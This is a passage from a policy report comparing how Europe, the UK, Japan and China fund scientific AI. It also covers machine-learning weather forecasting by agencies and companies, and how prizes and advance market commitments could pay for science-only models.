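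### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026, EuroHPC JU opened a much larger scheme for up to seven "AI gigafactories", sites where companies and researchers could train very large models. Groups of companies, investors and public bodies build and run the sites, and the EU and its member states promise in advance to buy some of the computing time (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). A bidder can then show investors that it already has a large, reliable customer, which should make it easier to raise the rest of the money.

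This is partly pull funding, because the state promises to pay for a service that doesn't exist yet. But the service is machine time, so the public pays for it even if a scientist uses it to train a bad model.

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the sums on offer:

| | Smaller sites (up to four) | Larger sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
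| Minimum size, in H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| EU money for all sites | Up to €2 billion | Up to €3 billion |

Member states must match the EU's money, so the public total could reach €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion. Most of this is not committed. The first-phase payments for all seven sites total €1 billion, the same amount that Stan (2026) describes as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. EuroHPC JU expects most of the public money to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

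EU governments have pledged less than the plan needs. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that 18 of the 27 have pledged a total of about €3 billion and the other nine have pledged nothing. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment. If nobody pledges more, the matching rule would limit public funding to about €6 billion.

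Companies have also become more cautious about the EU's plan for AI gigafactories. About 70 showed interest in an earlier version with five sites, but only about ten groups seemed likely to bid by the time the Commission was finishing the rules, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*.

The timetable has slipped too. Bids for the smaller sites are now due on 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bids for the larger ones are due on 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The winners have up to 18 months from signing to start operating the sites, so scientists may have to wait until late 2028.

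A larger site with the minimum number of chips could finish the example run in about seven and a half months if it ran nothing else. But the public will not control the whole machine. Antena 3 reports that officials have said public money will cover at most 35% of the investment. If the public received a third of a site's time and gave all of it to one model, the run would take nearly two years.

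The European Commission's science strategy sets aside up to €600 million of Horizon Europe money for gigafactory access. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 280 million GPU-hours, more than the 216 million that the example run needs. However, the money is meant for scientists and start-ups across the EU, and $2.50 now looks like a low price. The Commission could provide enough computing for a single science-only model only by turning nearly everyone else away.

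The tender requires a European-controlled organisation to lead each site, and the data must stay in the EU and under its law so that foreign governments can't demand access. The intended users include public authorities and businesses of every kind, so most of the models will probably be general-purpose. *The AI Gigafactory*, a critical essay on the scheme, cites an argument that contracts with private owners are a poor way to decide who uses such a machine and what for. That is a reasonable worry, but a government could also write a data restriction into a contract for a guaranteed share of time, at least for the hours it buys.

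### The United Kingdom

Britain has much less money and has focused more on narrow models. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) allots up to £137 million to scientific AI, out of £2 billion for AI between 2026 and 2030. UKRI, which distributes most British research grants, is responsible for delivering the strategy. The science ministry also has a small Sovereign AI Unit, which directly supports British AI companies and research projects.

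UK scientists get computing time through the AI Research Resource, a pool of public machines. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, cost £300 million together, and the government plans to spend £1 billion on expanding the pool. The government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* lists £36 million to upgrade Dawn, and UKRI lists up to £250 million for cloud computing. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the full £250 million alone would buy about 130 million GPU-hours, more than half of what the example run needs, but the government intends to share those hours among researchers.

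The government describes three main ways to get time on the machines. The last column of the table compares each award with a final training run the size of Evo 2's, which would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours on chips of this speed.

| Route | GPU-hours | Period | Share of a run the size of Evo 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for newcomers | Up to 10,000 | Three months | Under 1% |
| AI for science call | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | Six months | 12% to 60% |
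| System takeover | Up to 1,400,000 | Two weeks | More than 80% |

The takeover route suits model training better than INCITE's rules do, because it gives a team about 80% of the machine's capacity for two weeks. The government plans to offer it first to projects that serve its drug-development mission. That mission aims to produce drug candidates ready for trials within 100 days by 2030, according to a comparison of several countries' programmes by Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT, 2026). A takeover is still very small by frontier standards, since the example run would need about 400 of them.

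The award process can also be quick. The ministry opened the AI for science call in November 2025 with a deadline of 21 December, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Government launches AI for Science Strategy* (2025). INCITE applicants wait more than six months from the deadline to the start of an award.

An earlier call by the Sovereign AI Unit, in summer 2025, was specifically for training narrow models. One winner was Gábor Csányi's team at Cambridge, which develops MACE, a family of models that predict the forces between atoms so that chemists can simulate a material without a full quantum calculation at every step. The team trained recent versions on Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million calculations covering 83 million molecular systems. Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced the set on otherwise idle processors. MACE is about as close to science-only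 AI as any model discussed so far, and its early versions had only a few million parameters. Another winner was Nightingale AI, a health model at Imperial College London, which needs data about patients. The unit chose narrow models for their usefulness, whether or not they modelled people.

Britain's other distinctive choice is to pay for measurements. The government argues that materials science and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, and it puts collecting new data ahead of cleaning up old data. In June 2025, the Sovereign AI Unit gave seed funding of up to £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium that measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. OpenBind aims to produce 500,000 structures in five years, twice as many as the Protein Data Bank holds. At the average cost of the structures already there, £8 million would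 pay for about 100. OpenBind expects to pay much less per structure because automated equipment can measure the same protein many times with a different molecule attached, which costs far less than working out the structure of a new protein. The data will be less varied than the total suggests, though they should suit drug design well.

The government also plans to test whether it can use spare time on university computers to produce simulation data. UKRI will run three to five trials of ways to collect results from failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. Models trained only on published results learn mostly from successes, so negative results could be very useful training data.

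These measures do not commit Britain to science-only AI. The same strategy includes a plan to give researchers access to general-purpose AI tools, support for robotic laboratories, and work on "AI scientist" agents with ARIA, the government agency that funds high-risk research.

### Japan

MEXT sets Japan's policy on AI for science. According to the consultancy TIMEWELL, it adopted a basic strategy on 31 March 2026 that covers the five years to fiscal 2030 and includes the aim of developing Japan's own foundation models. JST's *Building an AI research pipeline* (2026) names two grant schemes, ARiSE and SPReAD, as the core of the ministry's plans.

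SPReAD makes grants of about ¥5 million to as many as 1,000 projects, or up to about ¥5 billion in all, according to AcademicJobs, a job-listings site. At 150 yen to the dollar, each grant is worth about $33,000 and would buy 13,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the smallest British award. That is enough to use or adapt an existing model but not to train a large one.

Japan's bigger projects rely on block funding, in which a ministry gives an institute a yearly sum and the institute's leaders decide how to divide it. The main recipient is RIKEN, the national research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer. In 2024, RIKEN began a programme to build scientific foundation models, partly by training existing models further on data from fields such as biology and materials science. A model trained this way keeps some of what the original model learned from human writing, as LOGOS does.

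Fugaku is poorly suited to training AI models, because it was designed in the 2010s for simulation and has no GPUs. In 2024, RIKEN, Fujitsu and several universities used nearly 14,000 of its processors to train Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters, mostly on Japanese text. By the usual rule, training the model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fiftieth of Evo 2's total. In late 2025, Nvidia and RIKEN announced a machine dedicated to AI for science, with 1,600 Blackwell chips. It could complete a run the size of Evo 2's in less than three weeks, but the example run would take about 15 years.

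FugakuNEXT, Fugaku's successor, will be much larger. RIKEN chose Fujitsu to design its main processors and Nvidia to lead the design of its GPUs, and it plans to start using the machine around 2030. The design targets include about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 60% of the peak speed of the 100,000 Blackwell chips in the example. At that speed, the whole machine could finish the example run in about five months. By 2030, however, such a run will probably be far behind the frontier, and hundreds of other projects will need time on the computer. RIKEN's approach resembles the American exascale project's and has the same weakness, which is that AI changes faster than the machine can.

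Japan also joined the Genesis Mission, becoming its first international partner on 4 June 2026, when MEXT, Japan's industry ministry and the US Department of Energy signed a statement of intent. *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (Gonokami, 2026), by the president of RIKEN, announced the agreement. Each country is to provide $500 million, and the partners will link American national laboratories with RIKEN and the University of Tokyo, according to The Nation's *Japan joins US Genesis Mission with US$1bn AI science funding drive*. The statement does not itself provide this money. The American half would be larger than everything Genesis awarded to research projects in its first year, and Congress has so far refused most of the mission's funding request, so some of the money may go to existing work under a new name.

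The outlook for the Japanese half depends on the fiscal 2027 budget. In August, MEXT requested a record ¥8,775 billion, 49.2% more than the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Education Min. Eyes Record 8.7 T. Yen in FY '27 Budget*. The request is weak evidence about AI funding because it also covers schools and universities, and ministries often receive less than they request.

### China

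China's government sets broad goals and expects state institutes, local governments and companies to carry them out. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which sets targets in three stages up to 2035. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) lists the "AI + science and technology" section as the policy's main contribution to scientific research. In that section, the State Council calls for scientific foundation models, open scientific datasets and AI upgrades to large research facilities. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party also calls for AI to lead a change in how scientists do research.

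The policy's science chapter also covers philosophy and the social sciences, where the State Council wants researchers to work with AI and study its effects on human judgement. China's definition of AI for science therefore includes AI used to study people. A data restriction would conflict with this stated policy as well as with scientists' habits.

China's spending on the policy is hard to estimate. The State Council attached no budget to it, and the comparisons by MEXT and Japan's Cabinet Office give sums for the American and British programmes but not for China's. Chinese supercomputers are also hard to compare with others, because Chinese institutions have largely stopped entering their newest ones in international rankings. The models are better evidence, since their developers publish some of them.

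The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with more than 100 research institutes, released ScienceOne in July 2025. The system combines a language model with tools that search the literature and run scientific software. The academy's developers built the published language models, which have up to 671 billion parameters, on open general-purpose models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The scientific training added knowledge to models that had already learned about people from those companies' data.

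Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government supports, took a similar route with its Intern-S1 line. It built the first version, also released in July 2025, by further training Alibaba's Qwen3 on about 5 trillion tokens, roughly half of them scientific. Intern-S1-Pro followed in 2026.

A state can build a large scientific model cheaply by starting from a general-purpose model that somebody else has already paid to train. Intern-S1-Pro was trained this way on 6 trillion tokens. If training had used all of its trillion parameters for every token, the usual rule would give less than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% of the example run. The true figure is much lower because the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, even the upper limit would cost about $30 million in rent, excluding staff, data and earlier experiments. A science-only programme can't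 save money this way, since no company sells or gives away a frontier-scale model that never learned from people.

### How the method of payment shapes the model

Europe's method is the slowest, but it is the only one of the four with a published plan for several machines of 100,000 H100 equivalents. Raising large sums takes many governments, and each wants something for its own country, which is probably why the Commission ended up with seven sites and two sizes instead of one very large site. The sites also need private investors, who will want paying customers. A consortium might accept a government's order for a science-only model as readily as any other, but it wouldn't build the site for that purpose.

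A small British unit can put out a call for proposals, choose a few teams and give them computing time within months. This works well for narrow models, which cost little and go out of date quickly. The arrangement also depends heavily on a few officials. A minister could add a data restriction to the next call without consulting anyone abroad, and a successor could remove it as easily.

Block funding offers the most continuity. RIKEN can keep a team together for a decade without applying for renewal every year, which neither INCITE nor a European consortium allows. Its leaders could also decide to train a model only on physical data without holding a competition, but outsiders have less chance to challenge a poor choice. FugakuNEXT also ties much of the programme to a design that RIKEN must settle years before anyone uses it.

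China's government has the most direct control over its institutes, so it could probably impose a data restriction faster than the others. It has instead chosen to spread general-purpose AI as widely as possible. Its state institutes can also build on strong commercial models, which makes their results look better.

Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and China could each easily pay for a training run the size of Evo 2's, and the United Kingdom and Europe already fund models that are close to science-only AI. None of the four has announced a frontier-scale model trained only on scientific data.

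| | Europe | United Kingdom | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | €107 million for the RAISE pilot; about €700 million for AI in science in 2025; up to €10 billion planned for gigafactories | Up to £137 million for 2026 to 2030, plus computing | About ¥5 billion in small grants; $500 million intended for the Genesis partnership; RIKEN's block funding | No total in the AI Plus policy |
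| Largest machine | JUPITER, about 24,000 H100 equivalents | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips | Fugaku, which has no GPUs; FugakuNEXT from about 2030 | Unclear |
| Main model | No single scientific model; EuroLLM among language models | MACE | Fugaku-LLM; RIKEN's scientific models are in development | Intern-S1-Pro and ScienceOne |
| Training data | Text in European languages | Quantum calculations on molecules and materials | Mostly Japanese text | General text and images, plus scientific data |
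| Data restriction | None | None | None | None |
| Use restriction | Horizon Europe research must be for civil purposes | The larger computing calls favour selected sciences | None across the programme; policy since March 2026 encourages research with military as well as civil uses, according to The Nation | None on subject |

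## Weather agencies and private machine-learning forecasts

European governments fund a science-only AI system that forecasts the weather four times a day. It was built by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation that 35 countries support. ECMWF developed it after Nvidia, Huawei and Google showed, within about a year, that neural networks could match or beat the best physics-based forecasts, including ECMWF's own, with a tiny fraction of the computing.

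### How a physics-based forecast works

A forecaster first has to know what the atmosphere is doing now. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure only parts of it, so a computer takes the most recent forecast for the present moment and adjusts it to fit the new measurements as well as possible. Meteorologists call the resulting complete map of the atmosphere the analysis.

A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the equations for motion, heat and moisture to move the analysis forward a few minutes at a time. The boxes in ECMWF's physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), are about 9 km across. Many clouds are smaller than that, so the model must approximate them, which is one reason rain is hard to forecast.

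Small errors in the analysis grow quickly. Agencies therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different versions of the analysis. If 15 out of 50 forecasts contain a storm, the forecaster can estimate the chance of a storm at roughly 30%.

### ERA5 and the learned forecast

A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network, which needs a long and consistent record of past weather. ECMWF had already made one, called ERA5, for the European Union's Copernicus programme. In a process known as reanalysis, it ran a single 2016 version of its forecasting system over decades of archived observations, producing hourly analyses on a grid of about 31 km. Old daily analyses would have been a worse record because they change whenever an agency upgrades its model. ERA5 is free to download, and climate researchers were the obvious users. AI developers began using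 it later and, as with the Protein Data Bank, paid almost nothing for it.

During training, the network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six hours later. The developers compare the prediction with ERA5 and adjust the network to reduce the error. To make a forecast, they give it today's analysis and feed each prediction back in as the starting point for the next, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. A 15-day forecast takes 60 of these steps.

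Such a network has no laws of physics programmed into it, but it still depends on physics models. One filled the gaps between the observations in ERA5, and one usually helps to produce the analysis from which the forecast starts.

### The shock of 2022 and 2023

Nvidia and its research partners introduced FourCastNet in February 2022. They trained it in about 16 hours on 64 GPUs, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,600 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour used for the example run. Its accuracy came close to ECMWF's over the first few days of a forecast.

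Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November and beat ECMWF's main single forecast on the variables Huawei tested. The company trained four networks, which forecast one, three, six and 24 hours ahead. Each forecast uses the longest steps that fit, because every step adds error. Training all four networks took about 295,000 GPU-hours on older chips.

Google DeepMind released GraphCast a month later, having trained it for about 21,500 chip-hours. Google says GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast, on more than 90% of the variables and cases tested.

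All three teams trained on earlier years, forecast the weather of 2018, and compared their errors with those of ECMWF's forecasts for the same dates. This kept the test data out of training, but it was easier than live forecasting. ERA5 uses observations made some hours after the moment it describes, so a model that starts from ERA5 has information that a live forecaster would not yet have.

ECMWF was well placed to test the companies' models because it could run them itself from its live analysis of the atmosphere. It did so for FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora. It stopped these experimental runs on 12 May 2026, when the second version of its own model came into service.

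### The agencies' own models

That model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF had a test version running four times a day by October 2023, less than a year after Pangu-Weather appeared. A single-forecast version became an official product on 25 February 2025, and ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). The ensemble model has 229 million parameters, compared with a trillion in Intern-S1-Pro.

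Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the errors of ECMWF's AIFS several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of its physics model. AIFS's rain forecasts are about 10% better, which gives between half a day and a day of extra notice. ECMWF evaluated its own model, but the committee of national experts that reviews its scores accepted the result. The committee also found that AIFS performs about as well as several other learned models, so ECMWF has caught up with the companies.

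The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three forecasting systems that use AI in December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) makes a single forecast, as NOAA's physics model GFS does. AIGEFS produces an ensemble of forecasts, and HGEFS combines that ensemble with the one from NOAA's physics model. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), AIGEFS uses 9% of the computing power that the physics ensemble needs. In NOAA's early tests, AIGEFS forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics ensemble's, and HGEFS consistently outperformed both ensembles.

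| System | Agency | In service since | What it produces | Computing per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | February 2025 | One forecast | One network evaluation per six-hour step |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | July 2025 | 51 forecasts | The same for each forecast |
| AIGFS | NOAA | December 2025 | One forecast | 0.3% of GFS |
| AIGEFS | NOAA | December 2025 | 31 forecasts | 9% of the physics ensemble |
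| HGEFS | NOAA | December 2025 | 62 forecasts, half of them from physics | That of both ensembles together |

AIGFS finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, according to CBS News. A NOAA scientist warned that the percentages given for its computing use leave out training. They also leave out the analysis of current conditions, which the agency still has to produce with a physics-based model on a supercomputer.

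Britain and China have mixed public and private work. The UK Met Office has been developing a model called FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, and has contributed to Google DeepMind's cyclone research. In 2024 the China Meteorological Administration announced three AI systems, covering the next few hours, the next two weeks and the weeks beyond. It has also entered ECMWF's contest for longer-range forecasts jointly with Fudan University. Early results from the contest show that machine-learning models mainly improve rain forecasts at this range, and add little for temperature and pressure beyond correcting the physics models' output.

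### Blur, extremes and rain

Most early machine-learning weather models were trained to minimise squared error, which blurs their forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town 40 mm of rain or to miss it. A forecast of 40 mm is right half the time and off by 40 mm the other half, for an average squared error of 800. A forecast of 20 mm is always off by 20 mm, for an average of 400. Training therefore pushes the model towards 20 mm, even though that amount will never fall. Across a whole map, sharply defined storms become broad areas of lighter rain.

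Newer models learn from a score that compares the whole ensemble with what happened. For a set of forecasts *X* and an outcome *y*, the continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are two forecasts drawn independently from the set, and a lower score is better. An ensemble that always forecasts 20 mm scores 20. If half of its forecasts are 40 mm and half are zero, the first term is still 20, but the second subtracts 10. The model does better by keeping both possibilities sharp. AIFS's ensemble and Google's WeatherNext 2 both train with scores of this kind.

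Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared learned and physics-based forecasts of record temperatures and winds around the world, and found that the learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the study compared two different kinds of forecast. HRES, the physics-based forecast, shows one possible future, which may contain an extreme. The learned models in the study mostly forecast an average of possible futures, which rarely contains one.

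Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. They defined a record as a temperature above the highest in ERA5 for that place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also scored 24% better than the physics ensemble at predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would occur.

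The argument is convincing for heat, but it rests on one year and barely covers wind or rain. A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's missed records to between 9% and 16%, so a bias that agencies already know how to fix caused much of that gap. The correction did not close the gap on the broader scores.

Heavy rain remains difficult to forecast. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson found that both of ECMWF's ensembles, the physics-based one and the machine-learning AIFS, gave early warning of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and that AIFS fell further short. They think one likely reason is its coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km. AIFS also forecast traces of rain over deserts where none fell.

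### Private models and hurricanes

Private models have pulled ahead most clearly in hurricane forecasting. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and a coarse model captures those well. A hurricane's strength depends on processes near its core, which a coarse grid blurs. AIFS fits this pattern, placing storms more accurately than the physics model but making them too weak.

Google DeepMind used public data to train its storm-forecasting model. The US National Hurricane Center, part of NOAA, keeps carefully checked records of past storms, and its staff helped Google train on them. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and an international archive of almost 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track and intensity were about as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The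 model does this on a 28 km grid, and the company says nobody fully understands how.

The model then performed strongly in its first season of live use. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami calculated that its five-day track error averaged 165 nautical miles in 2025, against 360 for GFS (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). Those figures were preliminary, covered 13 storms and left out ECMWF's model, which is usually harder to beat than GFS. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, also ranked Google's model best for the season (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). Franklin co-authored Google's cyclone paper, so McNoldy's assessment is more independent.

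In October 2026, forecasters relied heavily on Google's model for Hurricane Isaias. Several physics models predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, but Google's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). One storm proves little, as both the centre and Google have said of earlier successes, so the season-long scores are better evidence.

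These forecasts are also cheap to run. WeatherNext produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, so the 1,000 scenarios that Google now runs for each cyclone take less than 17 chip-hours, or about $40 at $2.50 per chip-hour. A smaller private model, *WeatherMesh-3*, makes a 14-day global forecast in 12 seconds on a consumer GPU.

Google released its newest model, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026. It takes in live satellite images, makes a new forecast every hour and shows surface temperature on a 5 km grid. According to Gizmodo (2026), it leads a live ranking run by the start-up Brightband. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports that rain forecasts improved by up to 60% when measured against a NASA satellite product on which the model trained, but by only 10% against rain gauges.

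### Build, adapt or buy

An agency that wants learned forecasts can train its own model, adapt one that a company has released, or take forecasts from a supplier.

A weather agency that builds its own machine-learning model has one main advantage: it can retrain the model when its other systems change, as ECMWF did with AIFS in 2026. ECMWF was about to upgrade its physics model, which would change the analysis from which AIFS starts. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the first version of AIFS did noticeably worse in tests with the new analysis, with errors in surface temperature rising by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained AIFS on trial output from the upgraded system and launched both on the same day. An agency that relied on a supplier's model would have had to wait for the supplier to retrain it, or delay its own upgrade.

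ECMWF could afford to build its machine-learning model, AIFS, because it already had the data, the staff and a system for scoring forecasts. It has also cut the cost of building such models for others. The AIFS software is open source, the trained model is free to download, and in 2025 ECMWF released a version of its ERA5 dataset prepared for training.

NOAA started from GraphCast, whose trained weights Google had published, and trained it further on its own analyses, which avoided most of the cost of training from scratch. It also inherited GraphCast's problems. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports better hurricane track forecasts than GFS but somewhat worse intensity forecasts, although NOAA's *Change Log* describes the intensity forecasts as comparable. In July 2026, NOAA replaced the squared-error score and trained the model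 on chains of predictions reaching 72 hours ahead. An agency can make changes like these without asking the original developer. But Google has since developed several newer generations of models, and an agency that adapts old releases will probably stay behind the company unless it adds something of its own.

Weather agencies already buy observations. NOAA, for example, pays companies such as Spire and PlanetiQ for satellite measurements of the atmosphere. Buying forecasts is different because forecasting is much closer to the agencies' own job.

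The hurricane centre's arrangement with Google looks more like an exchange than an ordinary purchase. The centre provides storm records and its forecasters' expertise, and receives forecasts and a say in the next model, which the two are still developing. In 2026, the centre added Google's model to some of the blended forecasts that guide its staff, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

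Lock-in could leave an agency unable to make good forecasts without its supplier, which could then raise the price, change the model in mid-season or drop the service. Open weights greatly reduce this risk. In August 2026, Google released the weights of WeatherNext 2 and its cyclone model, which it can't easily take back, and it allows agencies to use them for official forecasts. The newer model is less open so far, since Google asks users to fill in a request form for its 5 km forecast data. An agency could use the company's best forecasts and keep the option of leaving by maintaining its own model as a fallback, roughly as the hurricane centre can do with AIGFS and AIFS.

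Private forecasters also depend on public agencies. Google trained its models on ERA5 and other public records, and even WeatherNext 3 uses conventional analyses alongside its satellite images. Models that learn only from raw observations still lag well behind. If governments stopped paying for satellites, balloons and physics models, private forecasts would get worse too.

Cutting public funding for weather science is riskier than the low computing needs of AIGFS, 0.3% of those of GFS, might suggest. The White House proposed cutting NOAA's 2026 budget by about a quarter and closing its research office, but Congress did not agree. That office's staff helped to develop AIGFS, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), so the cut would have weakened the agency's ability to adapt a machine-learning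 model as well as its ability to forecast without one. In *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, ECMWF calls its physics model "indispensable" for fine detail and for linking the atmosphere to the oceans and land, even though AIFS beats it on most scores.

### Why weather suits a public payer

Weather models had free training data, and anyone can compare their forecasts with the weather that follows. This matters a great deal when the method is opaque. McNoldy told KJZZ that not knowing why the models are right makes forecasters uncomfortable, but they can still measure how often the models are right. Comparing forecasts with the actual weather is also the kind of independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

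The third advantage is a permanent public customer. Weather agencies must issue forecasts every day, so ECMWF did not have to persuade anyone that a better model would be useful. It had a budget, four forecast deadlines a day, and experts from its member states who would notice if the new model was worse.

AIFS is close to a pure case of science-only AI because its inputs are quantities such as wind, temperature, humidity, waves, soil moisture, the shape of the land and the time of day. Nobody required this restriction. Human-written text would be of little use to the model, so the state gave up little by leaving it out.

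Other fields share some of these conditions:

| Field | Free training data | Clear score | Standing public customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | ERA5 | The weather itself | Weather agencies |
| Waves, floods and air quality | Reanalyses and gauge records | Later measurements | Weather, water and environment agencies |
| Protein structure | Protein Data Bank | Newly measured structures | None; mostly universities and drug companies |
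| Fusion plasma | Partly, as laboratories hold much of it | The next experiment | A few laboratories |
| Materials | Mostly simulations | Slow, since somebody has to make the material | None |
| Mathematics | Developers can generate it | A computer can check a proof | None |

Weather agencies have begun to extend their machine-learning models to fields close to weather, which are the easiest to add. The second version of AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, with errors in wave height about 10% smaller than the physics model's. River floods and air quality could be added in the same way, because the agencies responsible for them already publish forecasts and measure their accuracy.

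Fields outside this group usually lack a customer. Protein structure prediction has free data and a clear measure of success, but no ministry needs new structures every day. Mathematics, the most likely field for a frontier-scale science-only model, has the clearest measure of success, but no agency's daily work depends on new proofs. A state that wanted such a model would have to create the demand itself, for instance by promising in advance to pay for results.

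## Advance market commitments and prizes

A state can use pull funding to create demand for proteins or proofs from science-only AI, through either a prize or an advance market commitment. A prize pays a set sum to whoever reaches a goal. In an advance market commitment, the state promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or to subsidise each purchase of it, if the product meets a stated specification.

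### How large the promise must be

Suppose a developer must spend a fixed cost *F* before it knows whether its model works. The model works with probability *p*, and success earns a reward *R*, net of the cost of running the model. On average the developer receives *p* × *R*, so entering makes sense only if that is at least *F*, or

*R* ≥ *F*/*p*.

If a model costs $300 million and has a 30% chance of working, the reward must be at least $1 billion for the developer to break even on average. The state would pay it three times in ten, so its expected cost is $300 million, the same as a grant that covered the developer's costs. Pull funding is therefore no cheaper on average. Its main advantage is that it deters developers who know their chances are poor, and developers usually know their own chances better than officials do. A developer that privately puts its chances at 10% would accept the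 grant but not pursue the $1 billion prize, because it would need $3 billion to break even.

Each additional rival raises the figure for every entrant. The table assumes that each entrant spends $300 million and has an independent 30% chance of success, and that those who succeed share the reward equally.

| Entrants | Chance that at least one succeeds | Reward needed | State's expected payment |
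|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $1 billion | $300 million |
| 2 | 51% | $1.18 billion | $600 million |
| 3 | 66% | $1.37 billion | $900 million |
| 5 | 83% | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion |

A frontier-scale scientific model might cost $3 billion to $8 billion to develop. At a 30% chance of success, even a single entrant would need a promise of $10 billion to $27 billion, which is more than the National Science Foundation spends in a year. If a narrow model the size of Evo 2 cost $20 million to develop, including staff and failed experiments, a promise of $67 million would be enough at the same odds.

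The state doesn't have to supply the whole reward if success also brings in other customers, as it usually does for vaccines and chips, but a maker of science-only AI would have few other customers.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. Kremer, Levin and Snyder review the scheme's first decade in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). They know the scheme well but are not neutral, because they helped design it.

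The scheme addressed the hold-up problem. A company pays for research and factories before it negotiates a price. Once it has spent the money, it will accept any price above the cost of making each dose, and the buyers know this. A company that expects this invests too little, or nothing. A binding promise made before the company invests removes much of the problem. Hold-up could be worse for a scientific model than for a vaccine, because one more query costs very little, so a government could bargain the price down almost to nothing once the training run was over.

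Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched the scheme in 2009 with $1.5 billion pledged by five countries and the Gates Foundation. It invited companies to compete for ten-year supply contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of those doses secured the same share of the fund, which Gavi paid as a subsidy on the company's early sales. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the expected need, so each secured $225 million.

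By 2016, Gavi-supported countries were receiving more than 160 million doses a year, enough to immunise over 50 million children. The price had fallen to $2.90 a dose by about 2019, when a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified for the scheme. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137 a dose at the time.

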